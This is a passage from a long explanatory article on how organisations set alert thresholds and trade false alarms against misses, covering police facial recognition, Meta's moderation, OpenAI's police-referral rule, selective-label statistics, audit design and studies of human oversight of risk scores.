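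These thresholds produce very few false alarms. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were true, a PPV of 99.5 percent, and that they led to 962 arrests. The false positive rate was 0.0003 percent, which implies that the cameras scanned roughly 3.3 million faces. In the laboratory, the PND algorithm had a false positive rate of 2.7 percent at a threshold of 0.8. At that rate, scanning the same number of faces would produce about 90,000 false alerts.

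Police have a good statistical reason to set a higher threshold for a live camera than for a database search, because almost nobody in a passing crowd is on the watchlist. A false alarm also does more harm, because the person is standing in front of the officer. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whose case Wilding and Boffey describe, says police detained him for 30 minutes after a false live match while he proved his identity. He took the Metropolitan Police to court.

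A PPV of 99.5 percent doesn't measure how many wanted people walked past without an alert. The police in Essex, east of London, reported a single false match in more than 383,000 comparisons, but that figure doesn't count missed people either. A system that never flagged anyone would have no false matches and would miss every wanted person.

Essex Police said it would set its system "at 0.6 or above" so that false positives would be equitable across demographic groups. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, noticed that this number came from tests of NEC's algorithm, while Essex used Corsight's. A score of 0.6 can mean one thing in NEC's algorithm and another in Corsight's, and the National Physical Laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable.

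The threshold Essex actually used was 55 on Corsight's own scale. Two evaluations measured how many watchlist members it detected at that setting:

| Test at a threshold of 55 | People on the watchlist correctly identified |
|---|---|
| National Physical Laboratory | 89% |
| University of Cambridge, with paid actors in the field | 50.7% |

The laboratory found a false positive rate of one in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800 people, and one in 5,700 with a watchlist ten times as long. It found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups. At the lower rate, 383,000 comparisons would produce about seven false alerts, but Essex reported one. A force that chose its threshold from the laboratory's results would expect to miss one wanted person in nine, but in the field test the system missed about half. Fewer hits and fewer false alerts are both what one would expect if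 faces score lower outdoors, which would make the same threshold stricter in practice. One reported error is too few to confirm this, and the size of the watchlists also matters.

An operator can pause a system instead of moving its threshold. Essex paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, and its last listed deployment was on 26 August 2025. It is unclear whether the campaigners' criticism influenced the decision.

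### Meta asks its software to be surer

Online platforms face the same trade-off on a far larger scale. On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that its software would need much higher confidence before removing a post. In the announcement, *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. That would be a PPV of 80 to 90 percent, better than any of the sepsis alerts, but at this volume it would still mean hundreds of thousands of wrong removals a day.

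Besides raising the threshold, Meta decided that it would generally wait for a user to report a less serious violation before acting on it. It kept scanning automatically for illegal content and the most serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. It also relaxed some of its rules, including those on hateful conduct, and ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged in a video that the company would catch less of the harmful content as a result.

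Meta later published figures on both kinds of error. In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, it said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. It also estimates the prevalence of harmful content, which is the share of all views that go to posts that break its rules. It checks a sample of views, including views of posts that nobody flagged, so the estimate includes rule-breaking posts that were missed.

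| Share of Facebook views | Last quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | About 0.09% |

Meta described prevalence as largely unchanged in most areas. It attributed the rise in bullying to a surge of such posts in March, and the rise in violent content partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Violent content rose by about 2 or 3 views in every 10,000, which is a relative increase of between a quarter and a half. Facebook users view so many posts that even this small change in the rate means many more views of violent content.

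The halving of mistakes doesn't necessarily mean that Meta's software got better at choosing posts to remove, because a company that removes half as many posts with the same accuracy also halves its wrong removals. The figures also don't separate the effect of the higher threshold from that of the other changes, and a post that the new rules allow no longer counts as harmful, however many people see it. Still, Meta estimated both wrong removals and harmful content left up, so outsiders can see that it accepted somewhat more violent content in exchange for fewer wrong removals. The British police chiefs published no such comparison when they lowered their threshold.

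### When does a chatbot company call the police?

At OpenAI, people rather than software apply the threshold for referring ChatGPT users to the police. The company explained in an August 2025 post that it sends conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who can ban accounts. If the reviewers decide that there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. OpenAI therefore has at least three thresholds, one for sending a conversation to a reviewer, one for banning the account, and the strictest for calling the police.

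On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged conversations about violence, and that employees had debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI confirmed the ban and said it had considered referring the account to the police but had found no sign of credible or imminent planning, so the account had not met its threshold for referral. It contacted the Canadian police after the attack.

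The case was missed because the rule for referral required evidence of an imminent plan, which a person might never type into a chatbot. The system had already flagged the account and people had read the conversations, so a lower threshold in the software would not have changed the outcome.

In a letter to the Canadian government at the end of February, OpenAI set out more flexible criteria for referring cases. Reviewers could now refer a case even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The company said it would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account under the new rule. It also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

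A rule that would have caught one known case is easy to write, and whether it is a better rule depends on how many other people it catches. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and two of the users will go on to attack someone. If a looser rule refers 500 of the accounts to the police, including those of both attackers, 498 of the people referred will not have planned anything. Some will be novelists and others teenagers in distress. OpenAI had defended its stricter rule by arguing that unnecessary referrals could invade people's privacy and distress young people and their families.

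Preventing two attacks might well justify those 498 referrals. But the benefit of a referral depends on what the police can do with it, and in Tumbler Ridge officers had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns. Judging the new rule would require knowing how many people OpenAI refers, how many of them the police consider dangerous, and what happens to the others.

### Do thresholds follow the error people can see?

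Organisations may move a threshold to reduce whichever error is more visible to them. The table shows who each error harms and which error had become visible before the change.

| Decision | Who suffers from a false alarm | Who suffers from a miss | What had become visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police chiefs raise the PND threshold | People in the database whom police wrongly suspect | Victims of unsolved crimes | False positives, through a laboratory test |
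| Police chiefs lower it again | The same | The same | Fewer leads, through officers' daily work |
| Meta requires more confidence | Users whose posts it wrongly removes | Users who see harmful posts | Wrong removals, through users' complaints |
| OpenAI loosens its referral rule | People reported to police without good reason | Victims of an attack | One miss, through the news |

The pattern fits the second, third and fourth rows well. Officers knew immediately when a search returned nothing, but someone wrongly placed on a candidate list usually never found out. A Facebook user whose post disappears gets a notice and can appeal, while a user who scrolls past a violent video may not see it as a software error. At OpenAI, years of unnecessary referrals might have attracted little attention, but a single missed referral before a mass killing became international news.

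The first row is harder to explain this way. No officer or suspect had to complain before the council raised the PND threshold, because researchers had looked for false positives and counted them. Measurement can therefore reveal an error that nobody notices in daily work. But the effect lasted only until the forces noticed that the new setting gave them fewer leads. The laboratory's figures described a risk to people outside the police, while the loss of leads affected people who relied on the system for their work and could press the council to change it. So making an error visible probably isn't enough, and it also matters whether the people who see it can put pressure on whoever sets the threshold.

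A company or police force may also move a threshold because it has learned more about how much harm its mistakes do. A mass killing might reasonably lead it to change a rule, even if nobody outside the organisation had heard of the miss. Politics also plausibly influenced Meta, which announced its changes two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The number of visible mistakes had not suddenly changed that month, but they had become more politically damaging. Trump and other Republicans had long accused Meta of censorship, and Zuckerberg described the recent election as a turning point towards free speech.

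The cases are also a biased sample. Organisations change thresholds all the time without telling anyone, and journalists tend to investigate the changes where an error has already become public. These four decisions will therefore make an error's visibility look more important than it is. A fair test would need a complete record of an organisation's threshold changes, with the reasons for each and the organisation's estimates of both kinds of error at the time. British police chiefs had part of this record in 2024. They knew the false positive rates and the number of lost leads, but not how many of those leads were any good.

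## What can be learned when only flagged cases are checked?

Most organisations with a flagging system find out the truth about cases that somebody chose to act on or check, but seldom about the rest. Police officers, for example, never see a candidate that a face search doesn't return. Researchers call such partial records selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, lending, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

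### Which outcomes come to light

Suppose that in the example of 10,000 cases and 100 targets, staff check every flag at the best threshold of 1.34 and nothing else.

| | Targets | Non-targets | What staff know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and checked | 75 hits | 889 false alarms | Both numbers |
| Not flagged, not checked | 25 misses | 9,011 correct rejections | Only the total, 9,036 |

Staff can calculate the PPV from the first row, but they can't calculate sensitivity, because they can't tell the misses from the correct rejections. Based on the flagged cases alone, sensitivity could be anywhere from below 1 percent, if all 9,036 unflagged cases were targets, to 100 percent, if none were.

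The checked flags show what a higher threshold would have done. At 1.69, staff would have had about 438 fewer false alarms and 12 fewer hits. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the lost hits outweigh the avoided false alarms. But the checked flags don't show which targets a lower threshold would have caught. If a manager raises the threshold to 2.90 anyway, staff will check only 37 flags and will stop collecting the evidence that the change was a mistake. This makes it much easier to find reasons for raising a threshold than for lowering it again.

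Retraining the model on the same records can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which a model with one adjustable number accepts every case that scores zero or more. The model's developers see outcomes only for accepted cases, all of which turn out well. Retraining on those cases raises the number to the highest value allowed, because there are no outcomes from rejected cases to lower it.

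In bail decisions, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, the outcomes are missing for the flagged cases instead. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that detention hides whether the defendant would have missed court or committed another crime, which is what risk scores are supposed to predict. If a high score leads to detention, the court sees the misses, because some released defendants reoffend, but can't tell hits from false alarms. This tends to push the threshold down and put more people in jail. Lenders likewise never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

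### How people learn from partial outcomes

In *Confidence in Judgment*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) explained how people can become confident in poor judgment when they see outcomes only for the cases they selected. An employer, for example, sees how new staff perform but never how the rejected applicants would have done. If 80 percent of all applicants would do well, even an employer who hires at random will see about 80 percent of the new staff succeed. Good training raises the figure further, and the employer may credit the interviews.

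When targets are rare, operators are more likely to trust the system too much when it doesn't flag a case than when it does. Even at the strict threshold of 2.90, more than 99 percent of unflagged cases are not targets, so an operator who checks a few of them will almost certainly find no missed targets.

*Endogenous sample selection* (Esponda and Vespa, 2018) tested whether people correct for outcomes they can't see. In each of 100 rounds, 134 participants voted for either a safe project with a known payoff or a risky one that paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad. The risky project was good one time in four, but participants had to work that out. Each participant voted alongside two computers, and the majority decided. Participants learned whether the risky project was good only if it went ahead. From round 26, they set a threshold, the highest safe payoff at which they would still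 vote for the risky project.

For 68 participants, the computers voted at random, so the risky projects that went ahead were a fair sample. For the other 66, the computers always voted for a good project and voted for a bad one a third of the time. Good projects therefore went ahead more often than bad ones, which made the risky option look better than it was. These participants' own votes mattered only when the computers disagreed, and this happened only when the risky project was bad, so the best choice was never to vote for it.

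| | Computers vote at random | Computers favour good projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 2 | 1 |
| Threshold for someone who takes the outcomes at face value | 2 | 3 |
| Average final threshold | 1.90 | 2.29 |

The first two rows assume a participant who neither likes nor dislikes risk. The averages come from Esponda and Vespa's *Supplement to "Endogenous sample selection"* (2018) and cover participants whose choices had settled. People moved the threshold in the wrong direction, though not as far as completely naive participants would have. The typical participant gave four to five times as much weight to rounds in which their own vote had decided the outcome. Almost nobody worked out the answer, although the history on the screen contained everything they needed. The mistake also reduced their payoff only slightly, since taking the outcomes at face value still earned about 94 percent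 of the best possible payoff. Larger stakes might have made people think harder.

Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) reached a more encouraging result in *Constructivist Coding*. People who received selective and biased feedback while learning a simple decision task performed no worse for it. They reconstructed their experience from what they knew about the task in general, rather than just storing the outcomes they had seen.

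A follow-up, *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010), tested this explanation in three experiments. In some tasks feedback depended on the participant's decision, and in others on the outcome. The researchers modelled people as judging a new case by its similarity to cases they remember, and compared assumptions about what people remember when they get no feedback. The results supported the idea that people fill in the outcome they think most likely.

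Filling in works well if a person's expectations are right, but it can't reveal a miss. An operator who assumes that every unflagged case in the example was a non-target will be right 99.7 percent of the time, and will remember 75 targets, all caught by the system. If the threshold were 2.90, the same operator would remember 18 targets, again all caught.

### When a correct alert looks false

Even checking a flagged case doesn't always show whether the flag was right, because the response to an alert can prevent the event it predicted. If a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the hospital's records may count the alert as a false alarm.

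Suppose the targets in the example are patients who will deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents deterioration in 60 percent of those flagged. Of the 75 correctly flagged patients, only about 30 then deteriorate, so the apparent PPV falls from 7.7 to about 3 percent. Apparent sensitivity falls from 75 to about 54 percent, because the 25 missed patients all deteriorate and now make up nearly half of the recorded events. A more effective treatment would lower both figures further. A model retrained on these records could learn that high-risk patients usually do well and stop flagging them.

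The reverse can also happen. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, more of those patients will die, and the model will look more accurate than it was.

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes these effects from selective labels, where some cases have no outcome to record, such as that of a detained defendant. A treated patient has an outcome, but it doesn't show what would have happened without treatment.

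A hospital could measure the effect of its alerts by withholding them for a randomly chosen group of patients and comparing the results. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that change outcomes, describes such hold-out sets, in which some patients receive standard care whatever the model predicts. The review notes that these are difficult to arrange for models that predict hospital readmission or death. It also covers methods that use only the data a live system produces. One of them, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, looks for changes in a stream of data and aims to identify whether the model caused them.

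*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a direct test, called OP-AB, of whether predictions are changing outcomes. It uses an experiment on a fixed number of cases to give a yes-or-no answer. That answer can change as staff learn to use a system, so the paper also proposes a monitoring version that repeats the test.

Another method compares patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. If an alert appears at a score of 25, patients scoring 24 and 25 should be about equally ill, and a clear difference in how they fare probably comes from the alert. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) extends this design to hospitals that keep updating the model or the threshold, so that earlier patients' outcomes affect how staff treat later ones. The design assumes nobody can manipulate the inputs, for instance by re-entering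 a pulse reading to push a worrying patient over the threshold. It also measures the effect of being assigned to treatment, whether or not the patient received it. The comparison is most informative about patients near the threshold, so it suits a hospital considering a small change to the threshold but not one that wants to halve it.

### How many unflagged cases should someone check?

Where a check can establish the truth about a case without changing it, the simplest remedy is to check some unflagged cases at random. In the example, about 0.28 percent of unflagged cases are targets at the best threshold, compared with 0.82 percent at the strict threshold of 2.90. An auditor has to tell these two small percentages apart to learn which situation the organisation is in.

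In 500 random checks, the auditor would expect to find about 1.4 misses at the best threshold and 4.1 at the strict one. Chance can easily hide that difference. The table compares rules under which the auditor concludes that the threshold is too strict after finding a certain number of misses. Each rule leads to a false warning about 5 or 6 percent of the time when the best threshold is in use.

| Random checks | Expected misses, best threshold | Expected misses, strict threshold | Misses needed for a warning | Chance of detecting the strict threshold |
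|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 4 | 59% |
| 950 | 2.7 | 7.8 | 6 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 5.6 | 16.4 | 10 | 96% |

Researchers often plan a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. To meet that standard, the audit needs roughly 900 to 1,000 checks. That is about as many cases as the system flags at its best threshold, so the audit could double the staff's checking work for that batch.

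Even then, the audit gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If 950 checks turned up three misses, the best estimate for all 9,036 unflagged cases would be about 29 misses, but anywhere from 6 to 83 would be plausible. With 75 hits, sensitivity could be anywhere from 47 to 93 percent. The audit can show that a threshold is far too strict, but choosing between two similar thresholds would take many more checks, and that choice usually matters little.

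### Looking just below the line

Banks use a less labor-intensive method, called below-the-line testing, to tune the systems that flag possible money laundering. A typical rule might flag customers who deposit more than a certain amount of cash in a week. To test the rule, analysts investigate a sample of customers who fell slightly short of that amount. If many of them look suspicious, the bank has a reason to lower the threshold.

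This can save a lot of work when the threshold is much too high. In the example, about 45 cases score between 2.55 and 2.90. An analyst who checked them all would find about 11 targets, or nearly one in four, and flagging is worthwhile at anything above one in 51 (about 2 percent). The bank could then lower the threshold and test the next band. It should stop before it reaches the band between 0.99 and 1.34, where only about 1.4 percent of cases are targets.

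The test can show that the threshold should move without showing how many targets the system misses. At a threshold of 2.90, the system misses 82 targets, and 71 of them score below the band the analyst checked. Some launderers may also score low because no rule measures what they do. They could move money through a chain of small companies and never make a large cash deposit, and an analyst who checks only near-misses of the cash rule won't find them. Banks therefore also need to check some cases at random.

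The analyst's verdict is also an imperfect label, because banks rarely learn whether a customer was laundering money. The test therefore usually counts cases that an analyst considered worth reporting to the authorities. An analyst who knows that a case came from below the line may expect it to be innocent. Mixing these cases, unmarked, with ordinary alerts would reduce that bias.

### Planting targets

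Airports can test screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener notices it, and then reveals that the object was a test. Screeners therefore learn when they have missed a test object, whereas they almost never find out that they have missed a real weapon.

Auditors can learn about sensitivity much faster by planting targets than by checking cases at random. If 1 percent of cases are targets, an auditor would have to examine about 7,200 ordinary cases to find 72, whereas an airport can plant that many itself.

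The result applies to real weapons only if they are about as hard to spot as the planted ones. Screeners may learn to recognise the test images, while a smuggler will try to disguise the weapon. Frequent tests also make targets more common, which probably makes screeners more willing to stop a bag. That is useful, but it means an airport can't assume the measured sensitivity would last if the tests ended.

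An inserted picture tests only the person at the screen. To test the scanner or the bag search, somebody has to carry an object through. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Seventy attempts are enough to reveal a failure that large, though professional testers may be better at hiding things than most smugglers.

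### Correcting for uneven checking

Many organisations check every flagged case but only a few unflagged ones. If they calculate sensitivity from the checked cases alone, it will look far too high. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, because patients who test positive are more likely to have the further examination that verifies whether they have the disease.

Suppose staff in the example check all 964 flagged cases and 1,000 of the 9,036 unflagged ones, and find 75 targets among the flagged cases and three among the unflagged. Among the checked cases, the system caught 75 of 78 targets, or 96 percent. But staff checked only about one in nine unflagged cases, so the three missed targets represent about 27. The corrected sensitivity is 75 out of 102, or about 74 percent. Begg and Greenes published the standard version of this correction in 1983.

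The correction assumes that staff chose the 1,000 cases at random, or for reasons given in the records. If nurses instead picked patients who looked unwell, those 1,000 might include 12 of the 25 misses. Scaling up would turn those 12 misses into an estimated 108 and give a sensitivity of about 41 percent, which is as misleading as the uncorrected figure but too low instead of too high.

Another condition is that every kind of case has some chance of being checked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can calculate a single answer from selectively labelled data when both conditions hold. When they don't, the paper offers only a range of possible answers for certain measures of error. The first condition fails if, for example, a judge reacts to something in the courtroom that nobody writes down.

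In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. If a child welfare agency never investigates a certain kind of report, there are no outcomes of that kind for a correction to weight more heavily. To fill part of the gap, they suggest that developers label a case as a non-target without an investigation if nearly all experienced staff would dismiss it.

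*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method of this kind in simulations modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline, where outcomes are available only for reports that staff chose to investigate. The method did better than the alternatives except when its own assumption failed. This exception matters because, if all the staff overlook the same form of neglect, the method will treat their agreement as proof that those children were safe.

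### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

When one decision-maker's choice prevents an outcome from being observed, the outcome may still be visible in similar cases that another decision-maker decided differently. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) used this idea to compare algorithms with human decision-makers, in a method called contraction.

Suppose two judges each handle 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 fail, meaning they miss court or commit a crime. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 144 fail. To test an algorithm, researchers take the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, whose outcomes they know, and remove the 100 that the algorithm rates riskiest. If 60 of those 100 had failed, 120 failures would remain among the other 800. Using the algorithm would then have led to 24 fewer failures than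 the strict judge's decisions, with the same number of people in jail.

The researchers don't have to guess what any jailed defendant would have done, but they can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge's. The algorithm is also credited with that judge's decision to jail the first 100 people, though it might have released some of them.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied a related approach to bail decisions in New York City. In their simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. They counted missed court dates as crime. These figures depend partly on estimates for defendants whom judges had jailed, so they are less certain than results from a field trial. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data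 from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that both studies relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. If one judge handled more serious cases, the comparison would confuse the effect of the judge's strictness with the effect of those cases.

A judge who looks strict may simply be more accurate. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an example in which judges decide whether defendants were negligent. The counts imply that each judge hears 600 cases with a negligent defendant and 400 with a diligent one.

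| Judge | Negligent defendants found liable | Diligent defendants found liable | All defendants found liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 570 | 20 | 59% |
| 2 | 420 | 120 | 54% |
| 3 | 330 | 180 | 51% |

Judge 1 finds the most people liable and so would look the strictest, but wrongly holds only 20 diligent people liable, compared with 180 for judge 3. A researcher who attributed the difference between the judges to their thresholds alone would draw the wrong conclusions. A bank comparing two teams of analysts has the same problem, because the team that reports more customers may have a lower threshold or be better at recognising suspicious ones.

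### Guarantees that need the missing labels

Some statistical methods promise to keep an error rate below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced one of the most general, in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). To limit misses, a developer takes *n* known targets, looks at their scores, and chooses the highest threshold for which

(known targets left unflagged + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

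To miss no more than 10 percent of future targets on average, a threshold set using 99 known targets may leave at most nine of them unflagged. This rule works for any model, even a badly calibrated one, because it only compares the known targets' scores with the threshold.

The guarantee assumes that future targets come from the same population as the known ones, which is rarely true when an organisation knows only the targets it has already flagged. In the example with a threshold of 2.90, the system catches 18 of every 100 targets. If a developer used only those 18 for the calculation, a guarantee of 90 percent sensitivity would mean catching 90 percent of them, so true sensitivity could be about 17 percent.

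To use the method properly, the developer needs targets from all parts of the score range. Finding 99 targets by checking cases at random would take about 9,900 checks if 1 percent of cases are targets. A limit on false alarms is much easier to guarantee because it needs a sample of non-targets, and when targets are rare, nearly every unflagged case is a non-target. The guarantee on missed targets also holds only on average, so a system that meets the limit overall can still miss many more targets in one group of patients than in another.

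### When checking costs too much

Whether a random audit is worth doing depends on how much harm each check does. In the example, using a threshold of 2.90 instead of 1.34 adds about 1,930 units of harm per 10,000 cases, where one unit is the harm of a false alarm. If each check does a tenth of a unit of harm, auditing 950 cases does 95 units. An audit that led to the better threshold would make up for that harm almost at once, even without counting the seven or eight missed targets it would probably find. If each check did as much harm as ten false alarms, the audit would do 9,500 units of harm, and the better threshold would take about five batches of 10,000 cases to make up for it.

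Some checks would clearly be unacceptable to carry out on randomly chosen people. Breast screening programmes, for example, would not biopsy apparently healthy women to count missed cancers. They can wait for interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) to appear in a cancer registry, as the MASAI trial did, but this takes about two years, and the software may have changed by then.

A child welfare agency could investigate a random sample of the reports it dismissed, but a visit can frighten a family and may lead to an intervention the family doesn't need. Having an experienced social worker review the files without knowing the original decision would be much less intrusive, but it would produce a second opinion rather than an outcome, and the files may omit what the first worker missed. Checking is easier for police face searches, because an examiner can compare two photographs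 that scored below the threshold without contacting anybody, as long as police don't arrest anyone on a possible match alone.

Checking a bail or loan decision requires making the opposite decision. A lender can approve a small random share of applicants below its cut-off and see who repays, but some of the loans will go bad and some borrowers will take on debts they can't manage. A court that released defendants at random would put other people at risk of crime, and one that jailed defendants at random would deprive them of liberty to improve its statistics. Comparing judges who already decide differently is a weaker test, but it puts nobody at additional risk.

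Where checks are expensive but possible, an organisation can spread them out, and twenty random checks a week add up to about 1,000 in a year. But if the software or the population changed halfway through, there would be only about 500 checks from before the change and 500 from after, too few to detect the strict threshold reliably.

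## Does human oversight correct a badly set system?

Organisations often defend an imperfect flagging system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. That person may have to do three different things. The first is to override a wrong output in a single case, as when a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert for a patient whose pulse is high only because she has just been walking. The second is to notice a pattern of wrong outputs, such as nearly every alert being false since the last software update. The third is to get the threshold changed. A nurse may dismiss false alerts all day without noticing that an update caused them, and a nurse who notices may have no say over the settings.

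Overriding flags can make up for a threshold that is too low, but hardly at all for one that is too high. In the example of 10,000 cases and 100 targets, a threshold of 0.59 produces about 2,750 false alarms and 8 misses. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 50, the total is about 3,140 units. Operators who dismissed every false alarm and kept every hit would reduce that to about 400, not counting their time. At a threshold of 2.90, equally perfect operators would dismiss 18 or 19 false alarms but never see the 82 unflagged targets, so the harm would fall only from about 4,100 units to about 4,080.

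People are more likely to correct both kinds of error if they look at every case along with its score, as workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, do. A software fault there produced the best evidence that oversight can work.

### When Allegheny County's scores were wrong

Hotline workers in Allegheny County decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20. It uses county records to predict whether a child will enter foster care or become the subject of another report. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and workers need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

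For nearly a year and a half, a fault caused the tool to read some items in the records as zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made.

| Reports | Share that workers chose to investigate |
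|---|---|
| All reports displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory only because of the fault | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers seem to have been right about many of the scores that were too low. The county offered services to more than half of the families that workers investigated from the third row, compared with 15 percent of those from the fourth row. Among reports that should have been mandatory, workers investigated about the same share regardless of how low the displayed score was, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

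They could do this because they had heard the call and could open the county records that the tool was misreading. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that caseworkers assessed the risk and made a recommendation before they ran the tool, so the score could not influence their first impression.

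The workers may not have recognised the wrong scores, because giving the score little weight and relying on the records would have produced much the same pattern. They did not ignore the tool altogether, since they investigated 71 percent of the reports that met the mandatory standard once they had it, up from 58 percent before. They corrected scores that were too high less often than scores that were too low, and still investigated more than half of the reports that the fault had wrongly made mandatory.

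The study tests whether workers override wrong scores, but it also offers some evidence that noticing the fault behind them is harder. Workers seem to have compensated for many wrong scores without realising that the tool was misreading the records, and the fault affected scores until December 2017. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the values it was using.

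New staff may be less able to compensate for a badly set system. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. This is a reason to worry that oversight will weaken as senior workers leave, though it doesn't show that newer workers would follow a wrong score.

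### Did workers narrow the racial gap?

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if every report the tool scored at 15 or more had been investigated. In their first analysis, using the tool's scores alone would have led to an investigation rate 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for White children. The gap was 9 points when workers made the decisions using the tool. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recalculated all the results in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper after the county supplied better data. The table gives the new figures. The rows for cut-offs other than 15 were calculated from their counts of children at each risk level.

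| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 10 or more | 89.7% | 75.8% | 13.9 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory reports only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

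At all three cut-offs, the tool alone would have produced a much wider gap than the workers did. The workers' gap was almost the same before and after the tool was introduced, so they kept the tool from widening it, but the workers and the tool together did little to narrow it.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily better, because some children may be in more danger and need more investigations. Cheng and colleagues also tried to measure accuracy. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was the subject of another report within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the tool was more accurate than the workers in the first analysis (51.0 to 46.5 percent) and less accurate in the second (48.4 to 50.4 percent). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more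 accurate. The measure is also questionable because an investigation can itself lead to foster care, and nobody knows what would have happened if workers had made the opposite decision.

The researchers also watched and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in 2021. In a blog post about the paper, GroupLens (2022), a research lab at the University of Minnesota, describes one worker who used criminal and medical records only to look for evidence that the parents were abusing drugs. The worker considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to the child's present situation, although the tool's first version counted criminal history as a predictor. A worker who disregards an old conviction may be correcting a score that is unfair to the family or discarding a useful warning, and it isn't possible to tell which from the interviews.

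*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared workers with and without access to a risk score. Access reduced racial gaps in investigations among children with low scores, possibly because a low score gave workers a better starting point than a stereotype about the family. If so, the score improved the workers' decisions, and the experiment shows little about whether workers can correct a bad tool.

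### What happens when radiologists see a wrong rating?

Radiologists also have independent information, since they examine the image themselves. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists and found that this did not protect them from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

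| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
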